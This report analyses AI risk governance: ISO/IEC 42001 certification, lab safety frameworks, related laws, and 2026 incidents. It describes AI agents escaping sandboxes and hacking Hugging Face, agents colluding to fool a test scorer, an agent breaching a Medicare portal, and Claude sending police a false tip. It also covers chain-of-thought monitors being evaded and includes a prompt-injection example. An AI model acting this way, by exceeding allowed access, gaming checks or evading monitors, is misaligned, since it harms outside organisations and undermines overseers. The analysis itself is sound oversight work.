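The company pays its certifier, which gives the certifier a commercial reason not to upset it. Researchers have studied this problem experimentally in other industries. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers, requires them to show that financial pressure does not compromise their impartiality. Accreditation bodies such as NABCB check the certifiers. According to Sigman, this includes watching an audit and repeating the accreditation review every year. Some firms sell certificates without accreditation, and a certifier interviewed by Sartoretto warned that nobody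 independent has checked those firms' competence or impartiality.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifiers that audit AI management systems:

- A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it may not outsource the audits.
- Each auditor needs at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI systems, 24 hours of audit training and recent auditing experience.
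- The audit team must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system.
- The audit must determine whether the management system is effective, whether the company has identified the controls it needs, and whether it has achieved its objectives for the system.

The last two rules direct auditors to look at results, although the company writes the objectives. The experience rule may be too weak for hard technical questions. An auditor with one year of AI-related work could confirm that a company tested its chatbot, but might struggle to tell whether the test was difficult enough. Certifiers can bring in technical experts.

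### An invented example: the chatbot that grants refunds

Suppose a hotel-booking company uses a chatbot that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds of up to €300. An engineer notices that the chatbot sometimes obeys instructions hidden in an email, such as "the manager has already approved this refund". Security specialists call this prompt injection.

The company records the risk and rates it as likely but moderate. It adopts a policy requiring staff to look out for suspicious refunds, and it plans a one-hour course for the twelve people in customer service. The head of operations signs a form accepting the residual risk. Nobody changes the chatbot or its power to issue refunds. The course might still reduce losses if staff learn to spot fraud in time.

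At stage 1, the auditor finds a risk assessment, a policy, a treatment plan and a statement of applicability, all properly approved. At stage 2, the auditor could still raise any of the findings in this table.

| What the auditor finds | Clause | A minimal correction |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the twelve employees never took the course | 8.3 | Train the three employees |
| Nobody checked whether the policy and course work | 8.3 | Choose a test, run it and record the result |
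| The chatbot gained its refund power after the last risk assessment | 8.2 | Repeat the assessment |
| The impact assessment ignores misuse by fraudsters | 6.1.4 | Assess that misuse and add it |
| The statement of applicability omits event logs without giving a reason | 6.1.3 | Write a justification, or start keeping logs |

The company could make all five corrections without making the chatbot any harder to fool. The second finding could lead to a real improvement, depending on which test the company chooses. It might give its staff a quiz, which a demanding auditor could reject because the course was meant to prevent fraudulent refunds. Or it might send the chatbot 200 hostile emails and find that 70 produce a refund. Clause 8.3 would then oblige it to review the treatment. It could require a human to approve each refund, or decide that the losses were tolerable and accept the risk again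 with better information.

The company could also earn its certificate without anyone learning how often hostile emails succeed, how much money fraudsters took last year, or whether the email that first worried the engineer still works. If the finance team booked the stolen money as ordinary refunds, the incident log would be empty and the auditor would have no incidents to sample. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier "can" consider complaints and performance data, such as defect levels, when it plans its audits. An auditor who checked these might find the losses, but some auditors might not check them.

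Annex B gives the auditor little help with prompt injection, which is not among its examples of AI-specific security threats (data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion). The list is open-ended, so the company still has to deal with the risk once it has identified it.

Risks can also change between audits. A month after the audit, the supplier of the underlying model might release an update that makes the chatbot easier to manipulate. The company must repeat its risk assessment when significant changes occur, but it may not recognise this update as significant, and the certifier might not return for another eleven months.

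### Do stage 2 and surveillance test more than paper?

Defenders of certification can reply that stage 2 is meant to catch companies that have written policies but don't follow them. An auditor who spends two weeks interviewing staff and watching them work will probably notice if the staff have never heard of the policy. Surveillance audits then re-examine the clauses on operation and improvement, including the duty to verify that risk treatments work, so a company that wrote its documents for stage 1 and then forgot them would have trouble keeping its certificate.

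This is a good reply to the charge that certification rewards documents alone, because it describes a real check on policy–practice decoupling, where a company adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. The check is weaker for a new company. The AIQI Consortium suggests that a company may be able to earn a certificate before its business is fully operational, if it can show that it has suitable procedures, policies and governance. Auditors may then have little to observe in practice until the first surveillance audit, which must take place within twelve months.

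Stage 2 is less reliable at detecting means–ends decoupling, where a company faithfully carries out a measure that does little good, because the result depends on the company's objectives. If the booking company aims for fewer than one hostile email in 1,000 to result in a refund, an auditor who follows ISO/IEC 42006 has to determine whether it has met that target, and a training register won't be enough evidence. If the objective is for every employee to complete the course, the auditor can confirm that the company has met it even if the fraud continues.

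Outsiders usually can't tell which kind of objective a company has set, because certifiers must keep most of what they learn confidential. A buyer can ask the company for its objectives, its statement of applicability and the results of its effectiveness tests. The certificate identifies which version of the statement it is based on, so the buyer can check that the company has supplied that version.

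### Outcomes at certified companies

Among certifiers, NSAI says the benefits of ISO/IEC 42001 include better management of AI risks, readiness for new laws and a competitive edge, and Sigman offers a similar list. Sartoretto reports that the Canadian pilot led to changes in audit requirements, guidance and assessor training. These accounts explain how certification could reduce harm, but none gives figures on whether certified companies have fewer AI failures than other companies, or than they had before certification.

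As with the NIST framework, testing whether the standard reduces failures would require comparing companies that use it with companies that don't. Researchers would also need failure counts from before certification, because careful companies may be more likely to apply. Researchers have used injury records to study older ISO-type standards in other industries. It is still early for such studies of ISO/IEC 42001, because the standard is only three years old and few if any companies can have completed a full certification cycle.

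## AI companies' safety frameworks and the laws built on them

The companies that build the most capable AI models also write their own risk policies, called safety frameworks. Each framework sets out which dangerous capabilities would lead the company to add safeguards, delay a release or stop work on a model. Unlike NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, it covers only that company's models and a few catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. California, New York and the European Union now refer to these documents in their rules, so a company may be fined for breaking a promise it first made voluntarily.

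### From capability threshold to decision

A framework starts with a capability threshold, which describes what a model must be able to do before the company treats it as dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has thresholds at two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

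The company then tests the model. OpenAI uses benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and asks experts to assess what the model can do. If the model reaches the threshold, or if the company can't rule that out, the framework calls for certain safeguards. At OpenAI, a Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Senior staff then decide whether the safeguards are good enough for work to continue.

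With a safety framework, a company chooses its response to a risk before any model poses it, whereas with a risk register, somebody chooses the response after noticing the risk. Choosing in advance gives a team about to launch a product less room to argue that the safeguard is unnecessary. But the company will use the safeguard only if it judges the model correctly. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

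Thresholds also become harder to apply as models improve. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It conceded that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The company therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

### Duties to write and duties to act

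The table separates what three frameworks require a company to write from what they require it to do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw partly on two outside assessments, SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). SaferAI is a research organisation, and the Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

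| Duty | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write or publish | Risk reports every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals | Internal reports on capabilities and safeguards, and public test results at major releases | Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a risk is acceptable |
| Install safeguards | Maintain or improve current protections against help with chemical and biological weapons | Have sufficient safeguards before release at the High level, and also during development at the Critical level | Lists measures that it "may include" |
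| Test safeguards | Keep trying to break its own protections, and discuss their effectiveness in risk reports | Lists possible tests without committing to them | Has an internal process for evaluating its safeguards |
| Stop | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Halt development at the Critical level until adequate safeguards exist | No clear commitment, and outsiders can't tell who could halt a release |

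Most of the firm promises in Anthropic's policy concern documents. The company will publish its risk reports, show the unredacted versions to at least 200 employees, and disclose when it has removed something from the public version. The reports go further than a register entry because they must analyse the residual risk and discuss how well the company's safeguards work. The policy also requires Anthropic to act, by keeping its existing protections against weapons misuse at least as strong as they are now. These protections include filters on the model's conversations and payments to outsiders who find ways around them.

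In one clause, however, Anthropic promises to keep to the descriptions of safeguards in its risk reports "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". The company could therefore drop a safeguard and still satisfy this clause by disclosing the change in its next report. Under the policy, it should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. About once a year, an outside reviewer will check whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments, focusing on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

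A company can also close a gap between policy and practice by changing the policy, as Anthropic did in 2024. After the policy's first year, Anthropic found that it had fallen short in four ways. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some test tasks without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and failed to design one set of tests around a required safety margin. It dealt with three of these by revising or clarifying the policy, for example by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It dealt with the missing techniques by tracking such gaps systematically.

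Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, which is plausible. It reported that the three-day delay produced better tests, so the company might have known less about its model if it had met the deadline.

### Weaker promises to stop

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, was much stricter about pausing AI development. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

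Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced that commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own. Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. It says that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

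Anthropic now promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost or that help to accelerate AI progress dramatically. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make a good case for their own safety and it has not yet matched them. Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough about competitors to tell whether either situation applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

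The argument about competitors may be right, since a pause by one company could leave the world no safer. But it makes the promise much harder to check. An outsider could check the old policy by asking whether a required safeguard was in place, while checking the new one would also require knowing what rival companies were about to build and how well those companies could defend it.

OpenAI made a similar change earlier. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own, which one of its expert reviewers called a "moving goalpost".

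Some commitments became stronger over the same period. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and monitoring for its most capable models and announced that it would rewrite its framework later. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching thresholds that the company had only imagined when it wrote most of the framework in 2023. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model), monitoring and safeguards that block actions. But the latest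 published framework still appears to be the April 2025 version, which does not include the new safeguards.

### Scoring the promises

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a researcher gave the framework a score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for exemplary treatment. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two other researchers reviewed all the scores for consistency. The team weighted the criteria by how important it judged them to be and counted four areas equally: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

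Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best provision for every criterion would have scored 54%. Anthropic's score is based on version 2.2 of its policy, so it includes credit for a pause commitment that the company has since dropped.

| Company | Overall score | Risk treatment score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% |
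| Microsoft | 18% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% |
| Magic | 11% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 8% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% |

Risk treatment here covers security against model theft, safeguards against misuse, measures against losing control of a model, and continued monitoring. Scores varied most on security. Amazon scored 74%, with nearly three pages of detail that named specific encryption standards, while xAI and Naver scored zero. Measures against losing control scored lowest, with a median of 6%. No company set a measurable target for its misuse safeguards, such as keeping successful jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) below 1%.

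xAI's results show how far describing a risk can get ahead of treating it. Its framework earned 22% for identifying risks, and the researchers considered its step-by-step account of how a chemical or biological threat could develop the best in the industry. On security, the same framework said only that the company had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

This assessment gives nearly all its points for written commitments. The researchers looked only at the frameworks, and they acknowledge that they scored whether a process was present, not how good it was. A company that promised a filter and never installed it would score higher than one that installed the filter without mentioning it. The researchers note that xAI broke a commitment to share evaluation results when it released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a report on the model's tests and limits).

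A few criteria call for evidence that safeguards are sufficient. Amazon received 50% on one of these because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of its security measures. No company scored above 25% on the equivalent criterion for misuse safeguards. Even on these criteria, scores depend on what companies write about the evidence in their frameworks.

There is a good case for scoring companies' promises, because a clear commitment made in advance lets employees, regulators and the public object when a company departs from it. The researchers also published their reasons for all 780 scores. They suggest that large safety gains could follow if companies adopted their peers' best provisions, but they assume that better frameworks go with lower risk, which they did not test. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

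### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute looked beyond the frameworks in its Summer 2026 index, which covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence, gathered up to 3 June, came from public documents, outside tests, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven independent experts graded the domains they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

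| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | C- |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The domains measure different things. The safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators to grade what companies have written. The risk assessment domain gives credit for tests actually carried out, whether by the company or by outsiders. The information sharing domain mostly covers disclosure and voluntary commitments, and one of its ten indicators is whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire.

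Only the current harms domain is meant to grade demonstrated outcomes, and it counts for a sixth of the overall score. If Anthropic had received an F in that domain instead of a B-, its overall score would have fallen from 2.66 to about 2.2 (an A is worth 4), which is still a C, the same grade OpenAI received.

Even in the current harms domain, only four of the nine indicators are benchmarks of how safely a model behaves. Others cover areas such as watermarks, privacy and military work. A benchmark measures how a model responds to test questions, which may not reflect how often it harms people. The institute warns that the domain probably understates real harm. Under the indicator closest to a controlled experiment, companies get credit for human uplift trials, which measure how much an AI model increases people's ability to do something dangerous. Such a trial measures the size of the risk.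 It would measure a safeguard's effect only if researchers ran it both with and without the safeguard.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, but both got better grades on current harms than Meta and xAI, which have one. This suggests that companies with published frameworks don't always have better outcomes. However, nine companies are far too few to show a pattern, and the experts' grades reflect many things besides risk reduction. A buyer who wants a safe model can still benefit from checking the domain grades separately, because a company with a good overall grade can have a weak one on harms.

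### Three decisions to add safeguards or hold back a model

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated a stronger set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It activated the protections because it could no longer rule out, as it had with earlier models, that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model could do this.

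The framework probably mattered here, because it specified both the danger and the response in advance. In October 2024, Anthropic had published a plan for these protections that included access controls, real-time filters, later checks on conversations, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Engineers were therefore building the safeguards months before a model needed them. Anthropic later described its policy as a "forcing function" for difficult work. But nobody can observe what the company would have done without the policy, and it might have built similar filters to protect its reputation.

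Anthropic also changed the standard shortly before having to meet it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, the company amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal the model. That may be correct, but the timing makes it hard to tell how much Anthropic relied on loosening the standard, rather than improving its security, to meet it.

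Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is weaker evidence for the framework. The Future of Life Institute reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software. This was remediation, because it changed who could use a dangerous capability. But the thresholds in Anthropic's policy cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, not hacking, so the company appears to have made one of its most important safety decisions without a threshold that required it.

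OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the best evidence that a framework can change a decision. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and explained that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. OpenAI released the model two days later.

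However, another OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both events as reasons for slowing down. After the break-in, the company paused some training for two weeks to make its systems more secure, and it might well have paused without any framework.

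The effect of the threshold is clearer for monitoring. OpenAI required monitoring during training and evaluation with tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High. Once it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools inside the company. The extra requirement followed the rating and applied to the model that had received it, so the framework was probably the cause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

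The framework left the final judgement to OpenAI. Less than four weeks after first raising the possibility of a Critical rating, the company concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The Future of Life Institute recommends ending OpenAI leadership's power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such decisions.

### Testing a safeguard with and without it

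*Constitutional Classifiers*, published by Anthropic researchers in January 2025, reports a test of an early version of the filters that later became part of ASL-3. The researchers ran the same 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the filters. The filters reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

The researchers also found that, with the filters, the model refused 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary traffic and took 23.7% more computing power to run. This risk had reached the fourth stage of the five-stage scale, because the filters' effect had been tested. It was less certain that the effect would last, because people can invent attacks that a computer-generated set does not contain. In a public challenge the following month, four participants got past the filters at all eight levels of difficulty.

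OpenAI's published figures for Astra are harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set of tests, researchers gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but the two models differ in many ways, so it isn't possible to tell from these figures how much of the change came from any one safeguard.

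A successful test can also become outdated when the model changes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting restrictions, but also harder to monitor. Many of OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. Astra was better at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The same monitors may therefore protect people less well with a newer model, even if the policy that requires them hasn't changed.

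### What the laws penalise

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to publish the required documents, fails to report a critical safety incident, makes misleading statements about its risk management, or departs from its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as violating a framework. The law sets no maximum level of risk, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework can comply even if its models become more dangerous.

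New York's legislature tried to go further with the RAISE Act. The version it passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have penalised companies for failing to reduce risk, whatever they had written down. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The amended law mainly requires companies to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and make truthful statements. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

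Penalising a company for departing from its own policy closes part of the gap between policy and practice, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. A lawyer will see a possible $1 million fine in "we will stop training if this test fails", and may suggest "we may consider appropriate measures" instead. Stelling and colleagues found plenty of such vague wording in frameworks that companies wrote before any fines applied, so the law can't be its only cause.

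Companies can also put their legal promises in a separate document. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that explains how its practices align with California's law and the EU Code. The document describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach, including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. This arrangement may leave a company's most ambitious promises outside the framework the state can enforce, although the ban on misleading statements could still apply to them.

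The fines are small compared with the cost of safety work at this scale. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing power for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in alone cost $4 million to $15 million. A company that cared only about the fine might find it cheaper to break a promise than to keep it. But a lawsuit from the attorney general would also bring bad publicity and lost business, which may matter more than the fine.

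The EU comes closest to penalising a failure to reduce risk. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that breach their duties up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a way to show that they comply with the Act. The Code carries no fines of its own, but signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

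Under the European Code, a company still defines what level of risk is acceptable, much as it would under NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, and commits to going ahead only if its model stays within that level. Unlike those two, the European rules let a regulator demand information, challenge the company's reasoning and require it to do more. To show that a company had failed to mitigate a risk, the regulator would need evidence about the model and its safeguards as well as a copy of the company's framework.

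## The agent incidents of 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into or misused other organisations' computer systems several times, although nobody had told them to. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. Both companies have since published details of what staff knew beforehand and what they changed. These details make it possible to follow three cases through the five stages and check whether anyone had reduced a known risk or only recorded it.

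### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the agents in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet, and left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products to see the models' full abilities. The agents escaped the sandboxes and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

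Besides the hacking thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had several specific warnings, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
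| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service | Security staff closed the gaps they had found and rebuilt the service |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Nothing, as it had not noticed |
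| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Nothing, as it had not noticed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown attacker | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19–21 July | A second monitoring alert led investigators to the agents | It stopped the tests, informed Hugging Face and told the public |

Before the break-in, this risk had reached the third stage, an implemented response. The response failed less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, because the agents found gaps that OpenAI didn't know about. But three of their early attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, so a quick check that day might have suggested that the repair had worked.

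The repair doesn't support the criticism that companies write risks down instead of acting on them, since OpenAI's engineers changed the system within about a day of opening an incident. With better documentation, the leaders responding to the July outage might even have understood what their colleagues saw in May and kept the tests switched off. The decision of 27 June supports the criticism better, because staff noticed the problem, investigated it and let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

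The evaluation organisation METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from the AI safety group Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

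METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes, so METR's findings don't show whether those fixes work.

### OpenAI's fixes and tests

OpenAI's first changes were clearly remediation. It removed the shared service from the research environment that the agents had escaped, blocked ExploitGym from running, and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the model that drove the attack.

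The longer plan, published on 26 August, mixes finished and unfinished work. OpenAI's technical report uses the label "Changes made" for tools the company "is developing" to test its own security and shut down evaluations quickly, and for a new incident escalation procedure described mostly in the future tense. Counting the items under that label would therefore overestimate how many had reached the third stage.

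OpenAI tested some of its safeguards by running its monitors over records of the incident, as described in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI concluded that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence, but OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitoring techniques specifically to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, so a new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test.

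OpenAI also built a test of how often a model attacks surrounding systems during ExploitGym tasks. It found in a preliminary comparison that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. This suggests that the company already had an effective way to reduce the risk in its products but hadn't applied it to its own tests. It had a reason to leave safeguards off, since a test with all of them on can't show what a model can do without them. OpenAI therefore also needs isolation and monitoring that work when the product safeguards are off.

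### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, about three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

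Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from papers tabled in the Australian parliament. The first OpenAI record in its timeline dates from 12 August, 54 days after the breach. By then, the company had been reviewing billions of past agent runs. The timeline includes no earlier record of a risk to the portal. OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission in May, but that problem differed from an agent attacking a website during ordinary research.

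OpenAI waited another 29 days before it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

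The delay mattered because only Services Australia could repair its portal. OpenAI's internal record did nothing to protect the portal until the company shared it. For almost three months before the email, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it. By 14 September, four days after the email, the agency was working on fixes and stronger security. The next day, its staff confirmed the flaw with help from penetration testers, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

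The changes OpenAI announced in August may make a similar breach less likely, but some agents can't be fully isolated. An agent that researches medical spending, for example, has to read websites. OpenAI's new rules allow live web access for some research work, case by case and with security controls, so OpenAI still has to prevent these agents from attacking the sites they visit.

### Anthropic's October report

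Anthropic had written about this kind of risk months before its October report. Its February report on sabotage described Claude Opus 4.6 sending emails and taking risky actions without permission, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, records that Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. A rate just under 0.01% would still mean almost 100 cases per million responses.

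More serious incidents followed. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January. Anthropic's first search had missed it, and staff found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

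Anthropic also built a filter that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The filter blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less severe behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effects, and it notified each agency.

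In one case, IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. IANS describes a narrower restriction, on "some types" of internet access. In both accounts, Anthropic changed the conditions its models run under, so the risk moved from the first stage to the third.

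### Cutting off access or watching more closely

The table shows how far each risk had moved through the five stages before the incident and after the response.

| Risk | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents escape from a hacking test | Response implemented, but it failed within two days | Effect tested for monitoring, mostly on records of the same incident |
| An OpenAI agent breaks into a website during ordinary research | No earlier record in the published timeline | Response implemented at the portal, and partly at OpenAI |
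| Claude takes unauthorised actions on real websites | Recorded | Response implemented for internal evaluations |

Anthropic's suspension of live access removes the opportunity to do harm. A model with no connection can't send a false tip to the police, even if nobody is watching it. But Anthropic will also learn less about how Claude behaves on real websites, where customers will continue to use it. The suspension applies only to evaluations, whereas the October report also covers Anthropic's internal use of Claude.

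A suspension also has to work in practice. In all four of Anthropic's earlier incidents, Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Somebody therefore needs to try to reach an outside address from inside each evaluation, and again whenever the set-up changes.

Monitoring is more useful when an agent needs web access to do its job, but it reduces harm only if somebody acts on the alerts. OpenAI's monitoring tool worked on 27 June, yet staff let the run continue. Under the company's new rules, staff should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This is more promising than adding monitors alone, though half an hour may be a long time when hundreds of agents are working together.

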